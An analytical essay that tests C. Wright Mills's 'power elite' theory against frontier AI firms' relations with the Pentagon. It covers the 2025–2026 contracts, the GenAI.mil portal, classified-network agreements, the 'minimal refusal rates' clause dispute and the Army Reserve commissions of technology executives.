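# AI firms, the military and the state as a power elite

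## What C. Wright Mills meant by a power elite, and how to test for one

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills used the term "power elite" for the leaders of large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of government when they share interests, move between one another's institutions and make the biggest decisions together. He argued that such a group had formed in the United States during and after the Second World War, and that it decided matters of war and peace while Congress and interest groups bargained over smaller matters. The book has had able critics, but it still has followers. Jacobin's *Reading C. Wright Mills in the Age of Trump* (2026) applies its argument to the country's present leaders.

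Frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are a new reason to examine Mills's argument. The American ones include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which Elon Musk founded. Their customers are mostly businesses and the general public, but they have also dealt with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Mills had carmakers, steel companies and aircraft builders in mind, and an account of General Motors in 1955 may not fit a company that trains AI models.

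### Three hierarchies and their command posts

Mills began with the growth of large organisations. In the nineteenth century, by his account, the American economy was made up of small, scattered producers, the federal government was weak, and the army was small and distrusted. By the 1950s two or three hundred corporations dominated the economy, the executive branch had taken on powers once scattered across the country, and the armed forces had become the largest and most expensive part of the government. Mills called the top positions in these three hierarchies the command posts. They were the two or three highest jobs in each of the hundred or so largest corporations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the officers around them, and the "political directorate" that ran the executive branch.

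Mills argued that power belongs to the position a person holds in an institution. He wrote that the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless without their institutions. A person in a command post therefore has power even while doing nothing, because their failure to act can matter more than a decision.

The leaders of the three hierarchies have much to do with one another because the hierarchies are so large. When small businesses made up the economy, many could fail without concerning any general or president. But a government with military commitments cannot let its key manufacturers fail, and generals cannot plan a modern war without knowing what the factories will produce. So the leaders of each hierarchy come to watch the decisions of the other two, and then to take part in them. Mills defined the power elite by this shared decision-making, as "an intricate set of overlapping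 cliques" whose members share decisions of at least national consequence. He admitted that he drew the elite's boundary "in charcoal". A low enough threshold would include too many people to count as an elite, while a high enough one would leave only a handful.

Mills did not think that a power elite exists at all times. In the 1930s, he wrote, President Roosevelt's government balanced farmers, unions and business against one another, and none of them could control the state for long. That changed during the Second World War, when corporate executives came to Washington to run war production and stayed on in political posts, and generals gained a say in the economy that they had never had in peacetime. If a power elite can form within fifteen years, it can presumably also dissolve, so evidence is needed to show whether one exists at any given date.

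### What holds the group together

Mills called the people who move between the hierarchies the inner core. Charles E. Wilson went from the head of General Motors to the post of Secretary of Defense. General Joseph McNarney moved from the military to the aircraft maker Convair, and Mills quotes the business press as saying that few people knew Convair's best customer, the Pentagon, so well. In letters from 1945, Lammot du Pont and Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, discussed a company executive's suggestion that General George Marshall join the board. Du Pont objected that Marshall was 65, owned no stock and knew nothing of industry. Sloan broadly agreed, but thought that Marshall's standing in Washington might offset the hostility to big business there.

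Mills also placed corporation lawyers and investment bankers in the core, because their work takes them into all three worlds. Several officials came from the New York investment house Dillon, Read, including James Forrestal, later the first Secretary of Defense. Mills suspected that many such go-betweens start out as agents of the powerful and only later join them.

Mills did not rely on careers alone. He warned against inferring people's policies from their backgrounds, since people of humble birth may serve inherited wealth and people from high places may speak for the poor. He gave more weight to the interests that the organisations shared. At the end of the war, the armed forces feared losing power, and the large corporations feared losing their contracts and their hold on their markets. Mills describes how the two sides agreed, each for its own reasons, on the timing and rules of the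 return to civilian production. Corporate officials also preferred military to civilian control of government research money, because they feared what civilians might want to do about patents. By 1954 the government was spending about $2 billion a year on research, some 85 per cent of it for national security. Military security took two-thirds of the federal budget announced in 1955.

The leaders also came to see the world in the same way. Mills called this view "military metaphysics", the habit of treating international affairs as basically military. The Pentagon promoted it through films, press releases and prepared speeches on a scale that no opposing interest could match. Mills thought the leaders themselves hardly needed persuading, because they already believed it. The campaign narrowed the range of policies that anyone would discuss.

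Mills denied that the history of his time was a conspiracy of the elite, and based his idea of a power elite on "quite impersonal grounds". Some members had planned and schemed, but only after the growth of the three hierarchies had made it possible. Members of the elite often had different motives, and often none of them had foreseen the results. Mills allowed for factions, clashing ambitions and an "often uneasy" alliance that drew together mainly in a crisis. He rejected the Marxist term "ruling class" because it assumes that the rich govern and that politicians and generals have no will of their own.

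Mills's theory therefore allows for quarrels between generals and corporations, up to a point, which makes it more realistic and much harder to refute.

### The middle levels of power

Mills placed Congress, the unions, the trade associations and the farm lobby at what he called the middle levels of power. He accepted that these groups could win things. Farmers had secured price supports, known as parity, that guaranteed them the purchasing power of their best years before the First World War, and Mills reports that their lobby was commonly considered the most successful in the country. But farmers had no say over war and peace. Union leaders had enjoyed the status of sitting on wartime boards, but by the 1950s they too had little influence on major decisions. Members of Congress answered to local interests that mostly blocked one another. Mills thought the textbook account of checks and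 balances described this level quite well, but that scholars were wrong to apply it to the whole power structure.

Mills's theory can be tested only if "major" decisions are defined independently of who makes them. If "major" just means "whatever the elite decides", any matter the elite lost would be classed as minor, and no defeat could count against the theory. In places, Mills names war, peace, slump and prosperity as the matters that count, so the theory can be tested against decisions about those.

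### Eisenhower's narrower phrase

Five years after the book came out, Dwight Eisenhower gave a related idea its name when he used his farewell address of 17 January 1961 to warn against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex" (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). He meant the combination of a very large military establishment, with three and a half million people directly engaged in defence, and a permanent arms industry, which the country had not had before the Second World War.

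The two ideas overlap, and people often use them as if they were one, but Eisenhower claimed much less. His complex has two members, the armed forces and the companies that make weapons, and it presses on the government. Mills put the heads of the executive branch inside the group, together with large corporations of every kind and their bankers and lawyers. Eisenhower also described a danger that might grow, from an industry whose "imperative need" he accepted, and he trusted "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to keep it in its place. Mills thought that the group already ruled and that the public had become too passive to stop it. (He had even used Eisenhower as a specimen: a general who became head of a university and then president.)

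Eisenhower also gave a less noticed warning in the same address, that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", people whose power over government comes from what they know. This warning may apply better than the first to firms that both sell AI models and advise officials on how dangerous the models are.

### Dahl's test and Domhoff's reply

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, was a leading proponent of pluralism, the view that power is spread among competing groups, none of which wins on every matter. In 1958 he argued that anyone who believes in a ruling elite would have to identify the group clearly enough that outsiders can tell who belongs to it. They would then have to find a fair sample of important decisions on which the group's preferences conflict with those of other groups, and show that it regularly prevails.

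Each step in the test prevents an error. If the elite's membership isn't clearly defined, a believer can add the winners to it afterwards. If preferences don't conflict, power can't be distinguished from agreement, because a company may get a policy that everyone wanted. And a single victory may be luck. Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who studied local elites, had seriously tried to examine a range of specific cases. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a defender of Mills, quotes the remark on the website *Who Rules America?*. Dahl also objected to theories that cannot be disproved. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can point to hidden leaders behind them, and then to others behind those, without end.

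Mills answered an earlier round of critics in the 1957 essay "The Power Elite: Comment on Criticism", reprinted in *The Politics of Truth*. That essay appeared before Dahl's objection, so a reply to Dahl has to come from *The Power Elite* itself, which contains the beginnings of one. Mills names specific decisions there: the atomic bombing of Japan, the entry into the Korean War, and the crisis over Dien Bien Phu, the French stronghold in Vietnam that fell in 1954. During that crisis Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed bombing the forces around the base and lost the argument. Dahl would presumably count that as a defeat for the military. For Mills it is evidence of a power elite, because the argument took place "within a small circle of men" and nobody outside the circle had a voice. Mills was asking who takes part in a decision at least as much as who wins,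 and Dahl's test identifies only the winner.

Dahl's method is also limited because it can only detect disputes that reach a decision, and Mills's point about military metaphysics was that some options never get that far. But Dahl has the stronger argument on secrecy. Mills wrote that there was reason to suspect, "but by the nature of the case, no proof", that part of the elite stays out of sight, and a suspicion that nothing could disprove does not support his case.

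Domhoff begins his defence by distinguishing three methods of studying power. The positional method looks at who holds the top posts, and the reputational method, which Hunter used, looks at who is reputed to be powerful. The decisional method follows particular disputes to see who gets their way. Domhoff writes that the pluralists ridiculed the first two methods and treated the third as the gold standard. In doing so, Dahl turned a dispute about who holds power in America into a dispute about method, and won it by starting from a definition of power that only the decisional method could satisfy. This complaint is partly fair, because posts are evidence and Mills never rested his case on them alone. But it doesn't supply the evidence Dahl found missing. If a group does rule, somebody should be able to point to disputes it won.

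Other early readers also thought Mills described power better than he explained it. One reviewer, in *Dissent*'s *The "Power Elite": Two Views*, granted that Mills had correctly identified where power lay but found his account of its causes ambiguous and inconclusive. The book's lasting merit may be its subject matter. John Summers points out in *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite* that it offered the first serious model of power to include the secretive national security agencies.

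### The end of the inner circle

More recent research has also damaged the theory's account of business. Mills thought that executives of different corporations came to share an outlook, and he called the interlocking directorate, in which one person sits on the boards of several companies, a "sociological anchor" of that unity. An interlock is a tie between two organisations through one person who holds, or has held, posts in both.

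For most of the twentieth century, a few dozen people tied American business together by sitting on a great many boards. Their effect was outsized because ties between companies grow faster than seats. A director with seats on *n* boards creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so two seats make one tie, five make ten, and ten make 45. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, found that this group has disappeared. More than 90 people sat on five or more major boards in 1974. In 2012 only one did, the university president Shirley Ann Jackson. JP Morgan Chase was an example of the older pattern. In 2001 all but two of its fifteen directors sat on other boards, and one held eight seats in all, according to The Conversation's *Corporate America's old boys club is dead*.

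Chu and Davis traced the change with records of over 27,000 directors on almost 2,500 boards between 1997 and 2010. From 2000 to 2010 the average company's ties to other companies fell from about seven to five. They argue that ties fell because boards' preferences changed. Boards had once prized directors with many seats for their contacts, but after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, such directors looked overworked and inattentive. From 2004 a leading adviser to shareholders recommended withholding votes from anyone with more than six seats. Fewer than ten people exceeded that limit, so the rule had little direct effect, but it was a sign that the contacts had become a liability. When Chu and Davis simulated boards keeping their old preferences, the network of 2010 came out much like that of 1996. Singh (2023) extended their method beyond 2010 and found further strong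 declines.

The loss weakens Mills's picture because shared boards helped executives form a common political outlook. In his account, an executive learns to think for the company, then for the industry, and in some cases for big business as a whole, which a person with seats on six boards has good reason to do. Chu and Davis simulated the effect on political donations. With the 1997 network, two executives who sat on the same board differed by an average of 24 percentage points in the share of their donations that went to Republicans, compared with 37 points for two executives picked at random. With the 2010 network, the gap between board colleagues widened to 30 points. The simulation assumes that each tie still influences people as much as it used to, but the results suggest how much a common outlook depended on the density of the network. Chu and Davis doubt that a cohesive corporate elite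 still exists in the United States.

The loss of shared directors weakens Mills's argument less than it first appears to. Mills warned that shared directors are no "clean index" of unity, since companies can coordinate without them, and having them doesn't guarantee coordination. The lost ties were also between corporations, so a company that has none left may still have a retired general on its board. The records cover large listed companies up to 2010, before OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. Chu and Davis raise the possibility that the elite has moved to private companies and to ones whose founders keep control through special shares, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. A founder with that control can commit the company without persuading a board full of other firms' executives.

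Dandaneau (2006), in *The Power Elite at 50*, reports another kind of doubt from Alan Wolfe, who wrote the afterword to the 2000 edition of Mills's book. Wolfe argued that capitalism had become global and depended less on allies in any one national elite, and that the military's share of the American economy had shrunk. A technology company with customers in a hundred countries can withstand the loss of a Pentagon contract more easily than Convair could.

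### Four questions

A usable test for a power elite needs both Mills's description and Dahl's standard of proof. Mills described an inner core and a coincidence of interests, so the test should examine which posts people hold and what each side stands to gain. Its central question is whether the group makes decisions jointly, because that is how Mills defined the elite. Dahl required evidence that the group regularly prevails, so the test should also examine what happens when someone outside it objects.

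| Question | Counts for a power elite | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Do the firms, the military and the executive branch share posts? | People with real authority in one hierarchy also hold, or soon take up, high posts in another, and they do so in some number | Only junior staff and occasional advisers move, or those who move have no say over dealings between the two sides |
| Do they share interests? | The same policy benefits all of them, and goes on doing so when the administration changes | One side gains at the other's expense, or a firm gives up business sooner than accept the government's terms |
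| Do they take major decisions together? | Leaders from both sides settle a matter of national consequence between them | One side decides and the other obeys, or the two merely agree on a price |
| Can outsiders overturn those decisions? | Congress, the courts, voters or employees object, and the decision regularly stands | Outsiders reverse a decision of the first rank, and not only its details |

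A "yes" to one of the first three questions proves little by itself. Any supplier and customer share some interests, and a company may employ a retired officer only to help with paperwork. Shared posts and shared interests without joint decisions are closer to Eisenhower's military-industrial complex than to Mills's power elite. Joint decisions are the strongest evidence but the hardest to establish, because a contract, an order and an agreement among equals can all produce the same signed document. The difference depends on whether either side could have refused, and what it would have lost by refusing.

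Answering the question about outsiders requires weighing the importance of each decision, since Mills would accept that Congress can win on the modern equivalent of farm prices. It also requires allowing for time, because a court may take years to undo what a department did in a week. Where secrecy hides the answer, as it often will with military contracts, the answer should be recorded as "unknown". Dahl warned against inferring a hidden elite from missing evidence, and it would be no better to infer that there isn't one.

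## The Pentagon's contracts with AI firms, 2024 to 2026

Contracts are the best-documented tie between the frontier AI firms and the Pentagon and show most clearly what each side wants from the other, but they are recent. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare". OpenAI deleted the ban that month. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it did so to let its work with the Defense Department proceed, amid confusion over whether its projects broke its guidelines. The Pentagon already bought AI from many suppliers. Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or about $2 million per company.

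In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It had made the pledge after staff protests in 2018, when it also declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Maven continued without Google, with Palantir, Amazon and Anthropic among the suppliers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

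In June 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI to develop prototypes for both office work and fighting, under a contract worth up to $200 million (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of spreading AI through the department. CDAO (2025) gave the aim as "agentic AI workflows", meaning software in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not name the missions. xAI received its contract even though President Trump, in a public quarrel with Elon Musk that summer, had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies (Albon, 2025).

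### From office software to classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for sensitive but unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using the site immediately, in a message quoted by Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The site had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million six months later, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. By September 2026 it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

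In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI portal. ChatGPT and Grok went live there on 31 August. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* describes the expected uses of ChatGPT as mostly clerical, such as planning papers, logistics and travel forms. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until it fell out with the company over limits on the model's use.

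The Pentagon required AI firms that joined GenAI.mil to supply their models for "all lawful uses", so they could not add limits of their own. According to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI agreed early and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal. It then agreed to the condition but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, which could still refuse some requests.

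Classified networks matter more because they carry intelligence and operational plans. xAI reached a deal covering them in February 2026. OpenAI followed on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that he also admitted it looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

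On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The press release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, although Nvidia is a chipmaker, Oracle mainly sells databases and computing, and, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

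Warren wrote to Hegseth in July because the Pentagon had published almost nothing about the terms. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether any company had obtained narrower wording than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. The terms may well differ, since one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose the sums either. The Miami Herald reported that an official told reporters some companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow.

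### What the released contracts contain

Most of what the public knows about the wording comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, an American news site, sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the 2025 agreements with all four firms and some later amendments. Of the contracts for classified networks, the government had released only OpenAI's. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

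Under the 2025 agreements, the firms agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Later versions added items for the firms to deliver, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the firms briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, data for testing models on military tasks, and its plans for adopting AI. The firms brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also comment on its strategy for frontier AI and join its staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis in a meeting room. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.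 In the 1950s, a company could learn about the Pentagon's plans by hiring a retired general, as Convair did. The 2025 agreements give AI firms some of that knowledge by contract.

The firms also forecast risks. According to the contracts, they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and their forecasts will help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the firms' forecasts have offered little evidence and focus on dangers that suit the firms, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer that independent assessors evaluate the risks.

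Khlaaf's objection is strong, because a supplier that warns of an arms race is also promoting its own products. But a firm knows things about its unreleased models that no outsider can know, so the Pentagon would need to hear from it anyway. The contracts recall Eisenhower's warning about a "scientific-technological elite", but the clauses that The Intercept describes let the firms advise on strategy without giving them any power to decide it.

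The amendment that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on 27 February goes further on staff by having OpenAI place engineers with the military to help it install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. OpenAI presents its staff's presence as a safeguard, because employees with security clearances can see how the military uses the model. The engineers may well do both jobs, but the jobs conflict, because it is awkward for an engineer to report a commander for misusing a system that the engineer is there to make useful to that commander. The amendment's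 "System Oversight" section might explain how OpenAI handles this conflict, but the government redacted all of it.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

AI companies train their models to decline some requests, and a soldier asking about explosives for good reason may get the same refusal as anyone else. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that one of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003, includes a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appears to accept this version on a separate form, which it and the government signed on 6 February 2026.

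OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appears to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft, but The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

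On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less, which Google and xAI had already partly supplied on GenAI.mil. It is unresolved whether OpenAI agreed. If Evans is right, OpenAI turned down a term the Pentagon wanted and still won the classified-network deal three weeks later, which would mean it had real bargaining power. If the signed form refers to the text the government released, OpenAI accepted a term it now denies accepting. The form is awkward for OpenAI, but it is a separate document, and two drafts could have had the same version number.

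### OpenAI's public limits and the contract wording

The day after reaching its classified-network agreement, OpenAI published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines", or uses it would not allow. It added wording on surveillance on 2 March, after criticism. The contract passages are narrower than the red lines.

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Contract wording that OpenAI published |
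|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
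| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones, such as "social credit" scoring | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

On weapons, OpenAI's contract forbids only what existing rules already forbid. Those rules are loose. As Warren wrote, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and its own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Altman's announcement also stayed close to that policy and did not go as far as the ban Anthropic wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI replies that its contract fixes the rules as they stood in February 2026, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. The published passages cite the directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control refers only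 to what "Department policy" requires, with no date.

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. It runs its own filters around the model, which it says let it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. This is a better safeguard than a promise because OpenAI can act on a breach without going to court. It is incomplete because, as Bloomberg Government noted, a cloud network can also run automated decision-making, though an operator can cut it off more easily there.

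The word "independently" is also open to interpretation. In a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken orders, one team plans to use OpenAI's models to turn a commander's words into instructions for the drones. OpenAI says this fits its policy. Because a person gives the order, the model arguably doesn't direct anything independently, but few readers of the red line would have guessed that it allows this.

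The March wording on surveillance is a clear improvement on February's. It covers data that the government buys from brokers, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. But Brad Carson, an under secretary of the Army in the Obama administration, told The Intercept in March that he did not believe the provision on intelligence agencies was in the contract. Another former official objected that a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves a loophole, because agencies often collect Americans' data while watching someone else. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had not yet signed the new wording on 3 March.

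The released papers don't settle the matter, because the latest amendment that The Intercept describes dates from three days before OpenAI announced the new wording. In September Evans repeated that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI has published more of its terms than the Pentagon has, and more than Google or xAI, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account of the rest.

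### How an Other Transaction agreement works

The 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Google are Other Transaction agreements, which are government purchases made outside the standard contracting rules. NASA first used them in the 1950s to move faster in the space race. They are exempt from two laws that govern ordinary purchases, one on competition and one on contract disputes. The government and the company can negotiate almost all the terms, including who owns the resulting software and data.

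The Pentagon began using other transaction agreements with technology companies after 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened an office in Silicon Valley to buy from start-ups. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the office, found an amendment of fewer than 150 words in the defence authorisation act for 2016 that let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production. Until then, the agreements had served mainly for research and prototypes, and a company with a successful prototype could wait years for a production order.

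The Pentagon describes a problem and invites companies to pitch solutions with short papers, slides and demonstrations. It then negotiates a prototype agreement with each company it picks. Because the pitching counts as competition, the Pentagon can later give a successful company a production agreement without inviting rivals to bid again. Losing companies have little chance to protest, and it's unclear how far they can challenge such an award in court.

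So the first agreement matters a great deal despite its low price. The public record lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement as competed. The Pentagon brought OpenAI onto its classified networks by amending that agreement, so it didn't need a production agreement.

The argument for these agreements is that the Pentagon is a minor customer in Silicon Valley. It can dictate how aircraft carrier builders keep accounts because it is the only buyer of carriers, but a software company with millions of other customers can refuse such terms. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases, but he also called them the perfect way to arrange a sweetheart deal and warned that a badly written one makes it hard to hold a supplier to account. Auditors have found that the Pentagon doesn't keep good track of the agreements.

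The Pentagon's use of other transaction agreements grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 agreements worth $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Most of the money still goes to prototypes and research, though follow-on production reached $2.2 billion in 2024, nearly double the 2021 figure.

### Ceilings and actual spending

The Pentagon has publicly committed little of the money in its $200 million contracts with AI firms. At signing, it obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 per cent of the contract's ceiling. By 31 March 2026, a month after the classified-network deal, it had added one dollar and extended the agreement by a year to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. It initially obligated the same amount to Google, according to the award notice reproduced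 in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). OpenAI also has a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for training on an AI platform. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that the Pentagon obligated the full amount, which brings the total for OpenAI's two agreements to about $5.5 million.

The real total that the frontier firms receive from the Pentagon is unknown and may be much higher. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under the May agreements, and its intelligence bodies may classify some or all of their spending on AI, as Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice.

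The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more broadly and found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for nine AI-related firms, about 0.6 per cent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. By comparison, the five biggest arms makers receive about a third of what the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. The nine include firms that only own a sizeable stake in a company with a recent AI award, so the total probably covers much besides AI models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, for instance, have shared a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022.

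The contracts are just as small compared with the firms' own finances. On the day OpenAI agreed to serve classified networks, it announced that it had raised $110 billion from investors at a valuation of $730 billion. The $200 million ceiling is less than 0.2 per cent of that one funding round, though money raised isn't revenue. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier the same month.

OpenAI has also been willing to forgo money from the government. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, according to the government's central purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). A year later it dropped its licence fee, which had been $15 per user per month, and halved its usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). At the old fee, licences for three million Pentagon users would bring in $540 million a year, so a company might reasonably give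 its product away now to win that kind of customer later.

### Dependence and shared interests

A frontier firm could lose its Pentagon contract without much financial harm. The Pentagon can replace any one supplier, but not immediately. Hegseth gave the department six months to move its work from Anthropic to another provider. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military was still using Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

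The Pentagon would find it much harder to do without all of the frontier firms than without one of them, since it has chosen to buy commercial models. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the limits that Anthropic wanted, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or settle for weaker models, but the three companies didn't insist. According to Albergotti, some OpenAI employees favoured joining GenAI.mil to avoid giving Grok an advantage. Pentagon officials reportedly hoped that the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The Pentagon says it uses many suppliers to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one company, but this policy also weakens each company's bargaining position.

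Even so, the two sides share an interest in spreading AI quickly through the armed forces. The Pentagon wants an advantage over China and other rivals. The firms gain a very large future customer, knowledge of its plans and a say in its strategy. OpenAI also expects to join a standing working group of AI firms, cloud companies and Pentagon officials. This shared interest has continued through one change of administration. In 2024, under President Biden, OpenAI lifted its ban and the Pentagon set up a unit to adopt models like ChatGPT. The large agreements followed under President Trump.

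The interests of the Pentagon and the AI firms diverge over who controls the models once the military has them. The Pentagon wants no limits beyond the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted some, but OpenAI settled for limits that mostly match the law. Mills's theory can accommodate such a dispute, but the firms' motives fit it less well. In the 1940s, fear of losing military contracts kept corporations allied with the generals. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work rather than accept the terms, and the publicly recorded sums suggest that the contract itself was a small part of what it risked.

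## Technology executives commissioned as Army Reserve officers

In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time officers who come from senior jobs in the technology industry. Most of them hold a company post and a military one at the same time, so the unit is a direct example of the shared posts that Mills described.

The Army swore in four technology executives as Reserve officers on 13 June 2025. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) described them as senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects" and encourage other technology workers to serve without giving up their careers. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who later joined OpenAI, swore in three more on 10 June 2026. All seven entered as lieutenant colonels.

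| Officer | Commissioned | Civilian position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer of Meta, the owner of Facebook |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer of OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company; formerly chief research officer of OpenAI |
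| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer of Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors |
| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Chief technology officer and managing director of Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm |
| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | Former vice president at Reddit; co-founder of Facebook's AI research arm |

By June 2026, Weil was no longer OpenAI's chief product officer, while the other three executives commissioned in 2025 held the same jobs as before, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). None of the seven executives came from Anthropic, Google or xAI.

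Palantir had the most Pentagon business of the first four officers' companies, including a $759 million Army contract for AI development. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that Meta announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril just before Bosworth took the oath, and that OpenAI announced its 2025 Pentagon contract within days of the ceremony. The two partners, Meta and Anduril, were competing to build the Army's next headset display. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) puts the defence contracts of the seven officers' companies in the billions of dollars. Pullara's position is harder to assess from outside because an investment firm's interests depend on which companies it owns shares in.

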